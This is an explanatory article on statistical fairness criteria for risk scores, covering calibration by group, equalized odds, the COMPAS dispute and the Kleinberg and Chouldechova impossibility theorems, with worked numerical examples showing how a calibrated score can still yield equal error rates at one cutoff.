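# Whether calibration by group and equalized odds can hold together

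## What do calibration by group and equalized odds ask for?

Calibration by group and equalized odds are two statistical fairness criteria for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend. Calibration by group applies to predicted probabilities. If it holds, 60% of the people in each group with a predicted default risk of 60% will default. Equalized odds applies to yes-or-no decisions and requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, every group has the same chance of a "yes". Both criteria drew wide attention in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. People have asked since then whether one system can satisfy both.

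### From a score to a decision

The outcome to predict, Y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. People with outcome 1 are "positives" and people with outcome 0 are "negatives", even if the event is unwelcome, so a defendant who is arrested again is a positive. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positives. When two groups have different base rates, L is the group with the lower rate and H the group with the higher rate. Some later formulas use the base-rate odds, which is the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. For example, a base rate of 40% gives odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

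The score, R, is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a person has outcome 1. To act on it, a bank or a court can set a cutoff, t, and flag everyone whose score is at or above t. The decision is whether a person is flagged. A "common" cutoff is the same for every group.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to judge a model's risk scores separately from the decisions based on them. Estimating a risk is a statistical task, while choosing a cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The people who build a model may not know the cutoff in advance, or it may change later. Sometimes there is no cutoff, because a doctor or judge reads the score directly.

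An invented example makes the quantities concrete. Take 100 people in each group and a model with three possible scores. In group L, 60 people have the score 0.2, 20 have 0.6 and 20 have 0.8. In group H the counts are 30, 10 and 60. Suppose also that the scores are right as probabilities, so that 12 of the 60 people in L with score 0.2 turn out positive, 12 of the 20 with 0.6, and 16 of the 20 with 0.8. That makes 40 positives in L. The same arithmetic gives 60 in H. A common cutoff of 0.5 flags everyone with 0.6 or 0.8, which produces a two-by-two table of decisions against outcomes for each group:

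| | L: flagged | L: not flagged | H: flagged | H: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 28 | 12 | 54 | 6 |
| Outcome 0 | 12 | 48 | 16 | 24 |

Four rates come out of each table:

| Rate | Meaning | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | share of positives who are flagged | 28/40 = 70% | 54/60 = 90% |
| False positive rate | share of negatives who are flagged | 12/60 = 20% | 16/40 = 40% |
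| Positive predictive value | share of flagged people with outcome 1 | 28/40 = 70% | 54/70 = 77% |
| False omission rate | share of unflagged people with outcome 1 | 12/60 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

(The false negative rate, also common, is one minus the true positive rate.) The first two rates are shares of the people with a given outcome, and the last two are shares of the people with a given decision. These denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait. For group L that would be 12/40, or 30%, which is actually one minus the positive predictive value.

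### What each criterion constrains

Calibration by group is a condition on the score, and no cutoff enters into it. In each group, among people with score r, a share r must have outcome 1:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, group = g) = r, for every score r and every group g.

The invented score passes. At 0.6, for instance, 12 of 20 people in L are positives and 6 of 10 in H.

Sufficiency is slightly weaker than calibration by group. Among people with the same score, the share with outcome 1 must be the same in every group, but it need not equal the score. A score from 1 to 10 can therefore satisfy sufficiency, although a 7 is not a probability. A score that satisfies sufficiency is easy to convert into one that is calibrated by group. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show in their textbook chapter *Classification*, it is enough to replace each score with the share of people with that score who have outcome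 1.

Calibration by group is attractive because it makes a score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. If a score of 0.6 went with a 50% risk in one group and a 70% risk in the other, anyone using the scores would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out that uncalibrated scores would give judges an incentive to take race into account when interpreting them.

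Calibration also tends to be easy to achieve. The best possible score, the true probability of the outcome given everything in the data, is calibrated in every group that the data identify, and ordinary machine learning tries to approximate that score. *Classification* includes a check on US census data in which a standard model for predicting income came out close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, with no special effort. But calibration does little to guarantee a good score. A score that gives every member of a group the group's base rate is perfectly calibrated, as Petersen and colleagues note, but it is useless for telling the members apart.

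Equalized odds requires the decision to be statistically independent of the group once the outcome is fixed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For a yes-or-no decision, it means that every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The invented example fails on both, since the true positive rates are 70% and 90% and the false positive rates are 20% and 40%.

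Equalized odds is appealing from the point of view of the people being judged. Two defendants who will both stay out of trouble have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they belong to, and so do two who will both end up back in court. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it can fail a requirement to flag the same share of every group. A model that works well only for the majority fails equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives its owner a reason to collect data that predict better for everyone else. The standard complaint is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalizing them can mean making worse predictions than necessary for some group. One answer in *Classification* is that unequal error rates show whom the mistakes harm, and that those people are often already badly off.

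Hardt and colleagues also applied their definition to scores, which gives a much stronger condition called separation of the score. Among people with the same outcome, the whole distribution of scores must be the same in every group. This is equivalent to equalized odds at every cutoff, because distributions match exactly when the share of people above each cutoff matches. For equalized odds, a court that uses a single cutoff needs only the shares above that cutoff to match.

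Balance, which comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, is a weaker condition on the score. It requires only that positives have the same average score in every group, and likewise for negatives. In the invented example, positives average 0.56 in L and 0.72 in H, and negatives average 0.29 in L and 0.42 in H, so balance fails.

Separation of the score implies balance, but neither balance nor equalized odds at a particular cutoff implies the other. If every positive in L has a score of 0.6, while half the positives in H have 0.3 and half have 0.9, the average is 0.6 in both groups. A cutoff of 0.5 then flags all the positives in L but only half of those in H. If every positive in H has 0.9 instead, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups, but the averages are 0.6 in L and 0.9 in H.

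Finally, predictive parity requires the decision to have the same positive predictive value in every group. A calibrated score does not guarantee this, as Chouldechova (2017) warned in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In the invented example, every score is calibrated, but the positive predictive value is 70% in L and 77% in H, because flagged people in L divide evenly between 0.6 and 0.8 while most of those in H have 0.8. The false omission rates agree only because the example has one score below the cutoff. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, find that a common cutoff generally breaks predictive parity even when the score is each person's true probability. Their version of predictive parity also requires equal false omission rates, which makes it the same as sufficiency of the decision.

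### One name, several conditions

As that last difference suggests, the vocabulary is not standard. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, collected some of the variants, and the sources above supply more:

| Name | Where | Condition it stands for | Falls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Chouldechova; Garg and colleagues | Sufficiency | Score |
| Calibration within groups | Kleinberg and colleagues | Calibration by group | Score |
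| Calibration | *Classification*; Benger and Ligett | Scores match outcomes in the population as a whole, groups pooled | Score |
| Equalized odds | Hardt and colleagues, for decisions | Equal true and false positive rates | Decision |
| Equalized odds | Hardt and colleagues, for scores | Separation of the score | Score |
| Equalized odds | Pleiss and colleagues | Balance | Score |
| Error rate balance | Chouldechova | Equalized odds | Decision |
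| Predictive parity | Chouldechova; Garg and colleagues | Equal positive predictive values | Decision |
| Predictive parity | Benger and Ligett | Equal positive predictive values and false omission rates | Decision |
| Predictive parity | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Sufficiency | Score |

The rationale for Pleiss and colleagues' choice is that balance generalizes equalized odds. If a score can only be 0 or 1, the average score of the negatives is the false positive rate and the average score of the positives is the true positive rate. Once scores can fall in between, the two conditions are no longer equivalent, as the example with 0.3 and 0.9 showed. From here on, "equalized odds" refers to the decision.

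### The COMPAS dispute

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and it published its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica obtained the scores of people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if their label was medium or high, and as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years.

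| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested: flagged / not flagged | 1,369 / 532 | 505 / 461 |
| Not rearrested: flagged / not flagged | 805 / 990 | 349 / 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants not to have been flagged. The decision therefore violated equalized odds by a wide margin.

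Northpointe answered that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, which is predictive parity. It also objected to ProPublica's grouping of medium with high scores. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that it had reported true and false positive rates, not predictive values. It added that flagging only "high" scores widened the racial disparity, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not.

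In a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that the accepted test for bias in such instruments is whether a score predicts equally well for each race. They found rearrest rates of 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants in the low category, 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high category. People usually summarize this reply as "COMPAS is calibrated". Strictly, the scores are not probabilities, so the findings support approximate sufficiency, and the gap between the groups is largest in the low category.

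Chouldechova then ran all the tests on the same data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated in her sense and had predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed by race across the range of cutoffs. Her definition of predictive parity covers only flagged people, and in ProPublica's counts the reoffense rates of unflagged Black and white defendants differ by about six percentage points. The base rates in her data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

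Those base rates are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Northpointe and the criminologists had looked at how often people with a given flag or score were later arrested, while ProPublica had looked at which people with the same later record had been flagged. Their findings therefore did not contradict each other. Whether any tool could have passed both kinds of test in Broward County was a mathematical question, and Chouldechova, as well as Kleinberg and colleagues, soon proved theorems about it.

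## What did the two impossibility theorems prove?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a score calibrated by group cannot also satisfy balance unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a decision with predictive parity cannot also satisfy equalized odds, apart from a few unusual cases. Both results appeared in the autumn of 2016, a few months after ProPublica's report, and both proofs require only school algebra.

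### Features, bins and scores

Kleinberg and colleagues describe each person by a feature vector, σ, which contains everything that is known about that person from the data. A share p_σ of the people with feature vector σ are positives. People with the same σ may have different outcomes, but no procedure can tell them apart. A feature vector can be more common in one group than in the other, but p_σ is the same in both.

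A "risk assignment" sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score. The sorting can depend only on a person's feature vector, but it can randomly split people with the same vector among several bins.

The invented example from the previous section fits this model. Suppose the data contain only the number of earlier arrests, in three categories, and that 20%, 60% and 80% of the people in these categories are positives. One bin per category gives the scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which are calibrated in both groups. Merging the top two categories into one bin would break calibration by group, because 70% of the people in L and 77% of those in H in that bin would be positives, and no single score would be calibrated for both groups.

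Two of the model's assumptions do not limit how widely the theorem applies. The sorting rule does not receive the group as a separate input, but the feature vector may include it, in which case the model allows the two groups' risks to differ in any way. The model also treats every p_σ as known. Real developers have to estimate these shares, so whatever is impossible in the model is impossible for them too. The theorem therefore holds for any algorithm and any amount of training data, and for human judges who assign scores.

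Suppose that a risk assignment is calibrated by group, that positives have the same average score in both groups, and that negatives do too. Then, by Theorem 1.1, either the two groups have the same base rate or every p_σ is 0 or 1, which means that the features determine every outcome.

### The proof

Assume each group contains both positives and negatives. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives, and y the average score of its positives.

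1. Take one bin with score v, and suppose it contains n members of the group. By calibration, v·n of them are positives. Their scores also add up to v·n. So within the bin, the total score equals the number of positives.
2. Add up the bins. The group's total score equals its number of positives, and dividing by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate, p.
3. Compute the same average from its two parts. Positives make up a share p of the group and average y, while negatives make up a share 1 − p and average x. Hence p = p·y + (1 − p)·x.
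4. Solve for y, which gives y = 1 − x·(1 − p)/p. On a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, this is a straight line through the point x = 0, y = 1. Its slope depends only on the base rate.
5. Balance means that both groups have the same x and the same y, so the point (x, y) must lie on both groups' lines. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only at x = 0, y = 1.
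6. No score is above 1 or below 0. If positives average 1, every positive has a score of 1, and if negatives average 0, every negative has a score of 0. The sorting treats people with the same feature vector alike, apart from chance, so no vector can include both positives and negatives. Every p_σ is therefore 0 or 1.

In the invented example, the base rates of 40% and 60% give the lines y = 1 − 1.5x for L and y = 1 − 0.67x for H. The averages from the previous section, 0.29 and 0.56 in L and 0.42 and 0.72 in H, lie on these lines. If another calibrated score averaged 0.3 for negatives in both groups, it would have to average 0.55 for positives in L and 0.80 for positives in H. A more accurate score moves each group along its line toward the corner where the lines meet, which narrows the gap between the groups but doesn't close it.

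The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* traces the conflict to step 2, where each group's average score has to equal its base rate. Groups with different base rates then have different average scores, so it is already hard to see how the average score for positives and the average score for negatives could both match across groups.

Step 2 is also the only place where the argument for x = 0 and y = 1 uses calibration, and a much weaker condition would be enough. Each group's average score must equal its base rate, but individual scores can be wrong. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, a paper about what finite lists of fairness criteria can certify, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) credit a still weaker condition to Stewart and colleagues (2024). The average score can differ from the base rate, provided it differs by the same amount in both groups. Loosening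 calibration therefore doesn't avoid the theorem as long as each group's average score still equals its base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a medical test. Suppose more women than men carry some disease, and a test estimates each person's probability of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things will be true, regardless of the disease's biology: the estimates will be systematically too high or too low for one sex, healthy people of one sex will receive higher estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex will receive higher estimates than carriers of the other.

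### What happens in the two exceptional cases

When prediction is perfect, two bins with scores 0 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. When base rates are equal, a single bin that contains everyone and has the common base rate as its score also satisfies them.

That single-bin score does not distinguish between individuals, and equal base rates do not guarantee that a more useful score will satisfy both conditions. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, demonstrated a similar problem for decisions. They simulated two populations with the same average risk, and therefore the same base rate, but one had more people at the high end. Applying the same cutoff to both produced a higher false positive rate in that population.

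Kleinberg and colleagues worked out when an informative score can satisfy all three conditions for groups with equal base rates. Here, a calibrated score favors the group whose positives have the higher average score. If one informative calibrated score favors group L and another favors group H, a developer can use the first for a randomly chosen fraction of people and the second for everyone else, keeping the two scores' bins separate. The mixture is still calibrated, and for the right fraction it favors neither group. If no such pair of scores exists, only the uninformative score satisfies all three conditions.

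If everyone with the same feature vector has to go into the same bin, even deciding whether an informative score can meet the fairness conditions is NP-complete, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known. Kleinberg and colleagues left open how hard the problem is when people with the same vector can be randomly split between bins.

### If the conditions hold only approximately

A practitioner might accept small violations. Theorem 1.2 covers this case. Suppose that the equalities in all three conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε, and define

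f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

If a score satisfies the conditions to within a tolerance ε, then either the two groups' base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or the average score of positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. Since f(ε) goes to 0 as ε does, a score can nearly satisfy the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Because of the square root, the theorem is informative only for small tolerances. If ε is 1%, f(ε) is 0.105, so groups with base rates of 40% and 60% would need a score that averages at least 0.895 among positives. If ε is 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32. The same base rates differ by only 0.2, so the theorem implies nothing about how good the predictions must be.

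Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound proportional to the tolerances. For a score calibrated by group, the average distance between score and outcome in either group, multiplied by the difference in base rates, is at most a weighted average of the two balance gaps. These gaps are the differences between the groups' average scores among positives and among negatives. With base rates of 40% and 60% and gaps of at most 0.05, the average distance is at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. For comparison, it would be 0.48 if everyone received their group's base rate as a score, and 0 for a perfect score. This bound therefore still constrains the score at tolerances where Theorem 1.2 does not.

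### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova's theorem involves no score at all once people have been divided into flagged and unflagged. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. For a group of N people with base rate p, the two-by-two table is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | N·p·(1 − FNR) | N·p·FNR |
| Outcome 0 | N·(1 − p)·FPR | N·(1 − p)·(1 − FPR) |

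By the definition of the positive predictive value, the ratio of negatives to positives among flagged people is (1 − PPV)/PPV. According to the table, the same ratio is (1 − p)·FPR divided by p·(1 − FNR). Setting the two equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the base-rate odds. For group L in the invented example, the right side is 0.67 × (0.30/0.70) × 0.70 = 0.20, which matches the false positive rate from the previous section. For H it is 1.5 × (16/54) × 0.90 = 0.40, which also matches.

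Suppose that two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, but different base rates. Only the first factor then differs between the groups, so their false positive rates must differ in proportion to the base-rate odds. With base rates of 40% and 60%, the odds are about 0.67 and 1.5, and the false positive rate in H would be 2.25 times the rate in L. A developer can in principle make any two of the three rates match across groups, but not all three.

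Chouldechova explained ProPublica's findings this way. Black and white defendants had different base rates in the Broward County data, so any cutoff that gave COMPAS predictive parity had to produce some imbalance in the error rates.

### The exception for decisions without false positives

The argument fails if the positive predictive value is 1. In that case (1 − PPV)/PPV is zero, and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rate and however many positives the decision misses. Here is an example with 100 people in each group:

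| | L: flagged | L: not flagged | H: flagged | H: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Outcome 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The base rates are 40% and 60%. Everyone flagged is a positive, so the positive predictive value is 100% in both groups. The false positive rate is 0% and the true positive rate is 50% in both groups. Predictive parity and equalized odds therefore both hold, despite unequal base rates and a decision that misses half of all positives. A laboratory test could behave like this if it never reacted to healthy people but detected only half of the sick.

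The first version of Chouldechova's paper, from October 2016, stated the identity for positive predictive values strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes this case. The 2017 version omits that restriction, so it is slightly too broad in concluding that any instrument with predictive parity must have unbalanced error rates. The difference doesn't matter for COMPAS, because about four in ten of the defendants it flagged were not arrested again.

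Matsui Smola and Smola state that when base rates differ and the decision flags at least some people, equal error rates and equal positive predictive values can coexist only if there are no false positives or no true positives. With no true positives, the decision flags only people with outcome 0, which nobody would want.

A further requirement closes the gap. In the example above, 20 of the 80 unflagged people in L are positives (25%), compared with 30 of the 70 in H (43%). The false omission rates differ, and so do the negative predictive values, which are one minus the false omission rates. To see that this always happens, apply the earlier reasoning to the unflagged column. Writing FOR for the false omission rate,

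FOR/(1 − FOR) = [p/(1 − p)] · FNR/(1 − FPR).

If there are no false positives, the right side is the base-rate odds times the false negative rate. This product can be equal for groups with different base rates only if the false negative rate is also zero, which means the decisions are perfect.

When base rates differ between groups, equal positive predictive values, equal false omission rates and equalized odds can all hold only if the decision reveals every outcome. The decision must be either perfect or exactly backward, flagging all the negatives and none of the positives. All four rates match across groups in the backward case too, and anyone who knew the decision was reversed could infer every outcome from it.

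### What Theorem 1.1 means for two bins

Kleinberg and colleagues remark that their theorem also covers yes-or-no classification, because a classifier is a risk assignment with two bins. They treat the share of positives in each bin as its score. Readers could take this remark to prove more than it does, so it helps to translate the three conditions into this setting.

Call the bins "flagged" and "unflagged". Calibration by group means that the flagged bin has the same share of positives in each group, and so does the unflagged bin. These are equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. The average score of the positives depends on how many of them are in each bin, so balance for positives amounts to equal true positive rates. Balance for negatives amounts to equal false positive rates in the same way. (If both bins have the same score, calibration alone already makes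 the base rates equal.)

The two-bin theorem is thus the result just derived from the two-by-two table. It requires equal false omission rates as well as the equal positive predictive values in Chouldechova's theorem, and this stronger premise removes her exception. It applies to a decision whose own two bins are calibrated. The remark does not cover whether a finer score behind the decision is calibrated.

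A third group, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in the Washington Post article *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They divided defendants into two risk categories, "low" and "medium or high". They started by observing that defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate within each category, although Black defendants had a higher overall rate.

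If the reoffending rate within each risk category is the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its members in the higher category, because nothing else can raise its overall rate. Its non-reoffenders are then more likely to be in that category too. Suppose that in both groups, 70% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend. A group with a base rate of 40% must then have 40% of its members flagged, and its false positive rate is 20%. A group with a base rate of 60% must have 80% flagged, and its false positive rate is 60%.

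Unlike Chouldechova's identity, this argument shows which group has the higher false positive rate. If only the positive predictive values are equal, the groups can still have equal false positive rates, provided enough positives in H go unflagged. If the false omission rates are equal too, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate, unless there are no false positives.

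### The general form

The results about scores and decisions are cases of a general conflict between sufficiency and separation. Both conditions can apply to any single output of a system, whether a probability, a score from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no decision. Sufficiency is about whether groups differ among people with the same output, and separation is about whether they differ among people with the same outcome. If base rates differ between groups, no output that leaves outcomes uncertain can satisfy both.

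Bayes' rule gives a short proof. For a particular output z in group g, the odds of outcome 1 are

P(Y = 1 | z, g) / P(Y = 0 | z, g) = [base-rate odds of g] · P(z | Y = 1, g) / P(z | Y = 0, g).

By sufficiency, the left side is the same in both groups. By separation, the last fraction is the same in both groups. The base-rate odds must therefore be the same as well, unless the fraction is zero or infinite. It is zero if only negatives receive the output z, and infinite if only positives do. So if even one output leaves the outcome uncertain, the base rates are equal. (For a continuous score, probability densities replace the probabilities.)

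Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a version of this with a diagram. Three points represent the group, the outcome and the output, and a line connects two points if they depend on each other directly. Sufficiency requires every path from the group to the outcome to pass through the output, which excludes a direct link between group and outcome. Separation requires every path from the group to the output to pass through the outcome, which excludes a direct link between group and output. The group is then connected to neither, so it is statistically independent of the outcome and the base rates are equal.

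The picture is valid only under an assumption about uncertainty. In their Theorem 1, every output must leave both a person's group and their outcome uncertain. An appendix weakens this to require uncertainty only about the outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, when base rates are unequal, a perfect score is the only exception. They count a score as perfect if it determines the outcome, even if its values are not 0 and 1. A perfect score that is also calibrated must equal the outcome.

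Their proof reduces to the one by Kleinberg and colleagues. It replaces each score s with f(s), the share of people with that score who are positives. By sufficiency, this share is the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated by group. The new score depends only on the old one, so it also satisfies separation, which implies balance. The six steps above then show that the new score equals the outcome.

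The general result applies to COMPAS's scores from 1 to 10 because sufficiency and separation don't depend on which numbers a system uses as labels. Theorem 1.1 requires the scores to be probabilities because it compares averages, but it assumes only balance, which is weaker than separation.

In every version, the conflict arises only when calibration and equal error rates are both required. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that Hardt and colleagues, working around the same time, could construct decisions with equal error rates because they did not also require anything like calibration.

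### Which output each theorem constrains

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' 2017 paper distinguishes definitions of fairness for decisions from definitions for risk scores. Sorting the impossibility results in the same way shows that each one places two conditions on the same output:

| Result | Condition given the output | Condition given the outcome | Both fall on | Exceptions at unequal base rates |
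|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, Theorem 1.1 | Calibration by group | Balance | Score | Perfect prediction |
| Kleinberg and colleagues, two bins | Equal positive predictive values and false omission rates | Equalized odds | Decision | Perfect prediction |
| Chouldechova | Equal positive predictive values | Equalized odds | Decision | No false positives, or no true positives |
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) | Equal positive predictive values and false omission rates | Equal false positive rates | Decision | No false positives |
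| Reich and Vijaykumar; Matsui Smola and Smola | Sufficiency | Separation | Any one output | The output determines the outcome |

None of the rows combines calibration of a score with equalized odds for a decision. Connecting the two would require calibration of the score to guarantee predictive parity for the decision, and it does not. As Chouldechova writes in the 2017 version of her paper, "well-calibrated scores can fail to satisfy predictive parity at a given threshold."

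Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, because a calibrated score's positive predictive value in a group is the average score of the people flagged in that group, and those averages can differ between groups. A cutoff of 0.5 produces the merged bin described at the start of this section. Calibration guarantees predictive parity only if the score has just two values, one on each side of the cutoff.

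In the first version of her paper, Chouldechova wrongly described it as "easily verified" that a score with the same meaning in both groups would also have the same positive predictive value in both groups after the cutoff, and she derived the conflict with equal error rates from that claim. In the 2017 version, she assumes predictive parity of the decision as a separate premise. A calibrated score with a common cutoff meets that premise only if flagged people have the same average score in both groups. If those averages differ, the identity no longer rules out equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

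## How can a calibrated score lead to decisions with equal error rates?

Calibration by group fixes the share of positives at each score, but not how many members of each group have that score. For some distributions of scores, using the same cutoff for both groups flags the same share of positives in each group and the same share of negatives in each, even when the base rates differ and the predictions are often wrong.

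### An example with four scores

Take 10,000 people in each group, with a base rate of 20% in L and 50% in H, and a model with four possible scores. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score | L: people | L: positives | H: people | H: positives | Share positive, L and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,560 | 328 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% and 5% |
| 0.3 | 240 | 72 | 3,000 | 900 | 30% and 30% |
| 0.4 | 2,560 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 400 | 40% and 40% |
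| 0.9 | 640 | 576 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 90% and 90% |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 20% and 50% |

The last column shows that the score is calibrated by group. At a score of 0.4, for instance, 1,024 of 2,560 people in L and 400 of 1,000 in H are positives.

Now suppose that missing a positive is one and a half times as bad as flagging a negative. Flagging someone with risk r is worthwhile if 1.5·r is at least 1 − r, which means that r is at least 0.4. Reich and Vijaykumar assume a decision-maker who sets the cutoff in this way. Since the score is calibrated by group, the cutoff is the same for both groups. Flagging everyone at 0.4 or above gives these decisions:

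| | L: flagged | L: not flagged | H: flagged | H: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1,600 | 400 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcome 0 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The true positive rate is 1,600/2,000 = 80% in L and 4,000/5,000 = 80% in H. The false positive rate is 1,600/8,000 = 20% in L and 1,000/5,000 = 20% in H. So equalized odds holds exactly, with one common cutoff and no randomization. Prediction is far from perfect, since the decision is wrong for 2,000 people in each group.

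The two groups have the same error rates but different distributions of scores. In L, most of the flagged positives have a score of 0.4 (1,024 of 1,600). In H, nine in ten of the flagged positives have a score of 0.9. H also has 3,000 people at 0.3, just below the cutoff, including 900 positives who go unflagged. L has hardly anyone at 0.3 but 2,560 people at 0.4, just above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to flag the people at 0.3 as well would raise the true positive rate to 98% in H but only to 83.6% in L.

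### Why the example breaks neither theorem

Chouldechova's theorem concerns the decision, and it implies that this decision must fail predictive parity. It does. Half of the flagged people in L are positives (1,600 of 3,200), compared with 80% of those in H (4,000 of 5,000). Putting these numbers into Chouldechova's identity gives the same false positive rate for both groups:

- For L, the base-rate odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.25 × (0.5/0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2.
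- For H, the base-rate odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1, and 1 × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2.

The difference in positive predictive values exactly offsets the difference in base-rate odds. The positive predictive values differ because flagged people have an average score of 0.5 in L and 0.8 in H. The false omission rates differ too, at 400/6,800 = 6% in L and 1,000/5,000 = 20% in H.

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues concerns the score, and it implies that a calibrated score like this one must fail balance. Here are the average scores:

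| | L | H |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 966/2,000 = 0.483 | 3,675/5,000 = 0.735 |
| Negatives | 1,034/8,000 = 0.129 | 1,325/5,000 = 0.265 |

(Each numerator is the sum of the scores. For the positives in L, it is 328 × 0.05 + 72 × 0.3 + 1,024 × 0.4 + 576 × 0.9 = 966.) Balance fails by a lot for both outcomes.

So the score satisfies calibration by group but not balance, and the decision satisfies equalized odds but not predictive parity.

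### Balance averages over every cutoff

Positives are equally likely to be flagged in both groups even though their average scores are 0.483 and 0.735. This is possible because an average score depends on what would happen at every possible cutoff, including cutoffs that nobody uses.

Pick a cutoff at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Someone with a score of 0.9 is at or above the cutoff 90% of the time, and someone with a score of 0.05 is at or above it 5% of the time. In general, a person's score is the share of possible cutoffs that would flag that person. Averaging over all the positives in a group gives

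average score of positives = true positive rate, averaged uniformly over all cutoffs from 0 to 1.

The same argument for negatives gives the false positive rate averaged over all cutoffs. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) derive this relation with a line of calculus and use it to show that, if the cutoff is random in this way, a model's expected error rate equals the average distance between its scores and the outcomes. The relation holds for any score between 0 and 1, calibrated or not.

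In the example there are only five ranges of cutoffs to consider, because moving the cutoff between two neighboring scores changes nobody's decision:

| Cutoff | Share of all cutoffs | True positive rate, L | True positive rate, H | False positive rate, L | False positive rate, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.3 | 25% | 83.6% | 98% | 22.1% | 62% |
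| Above 0.3, up to 0.4 | 10% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.9 | 50% | 28.8% | 72% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Above 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 48.3% | 73.5% | 12.9% | 26.5% |

The bottom row reproduces the average scores. For the positives in L, the calculation is 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.836 + 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.288 = 0.483.

Balance therefore requires the error rates to match on average across all cutoffs. If the error rates in the example matched at every cutoff, their averages would match too, which Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out. But the theorem doesn't determine at which cutoffs they must differ, so they could still match at the one cutoff that a court or bank uses.

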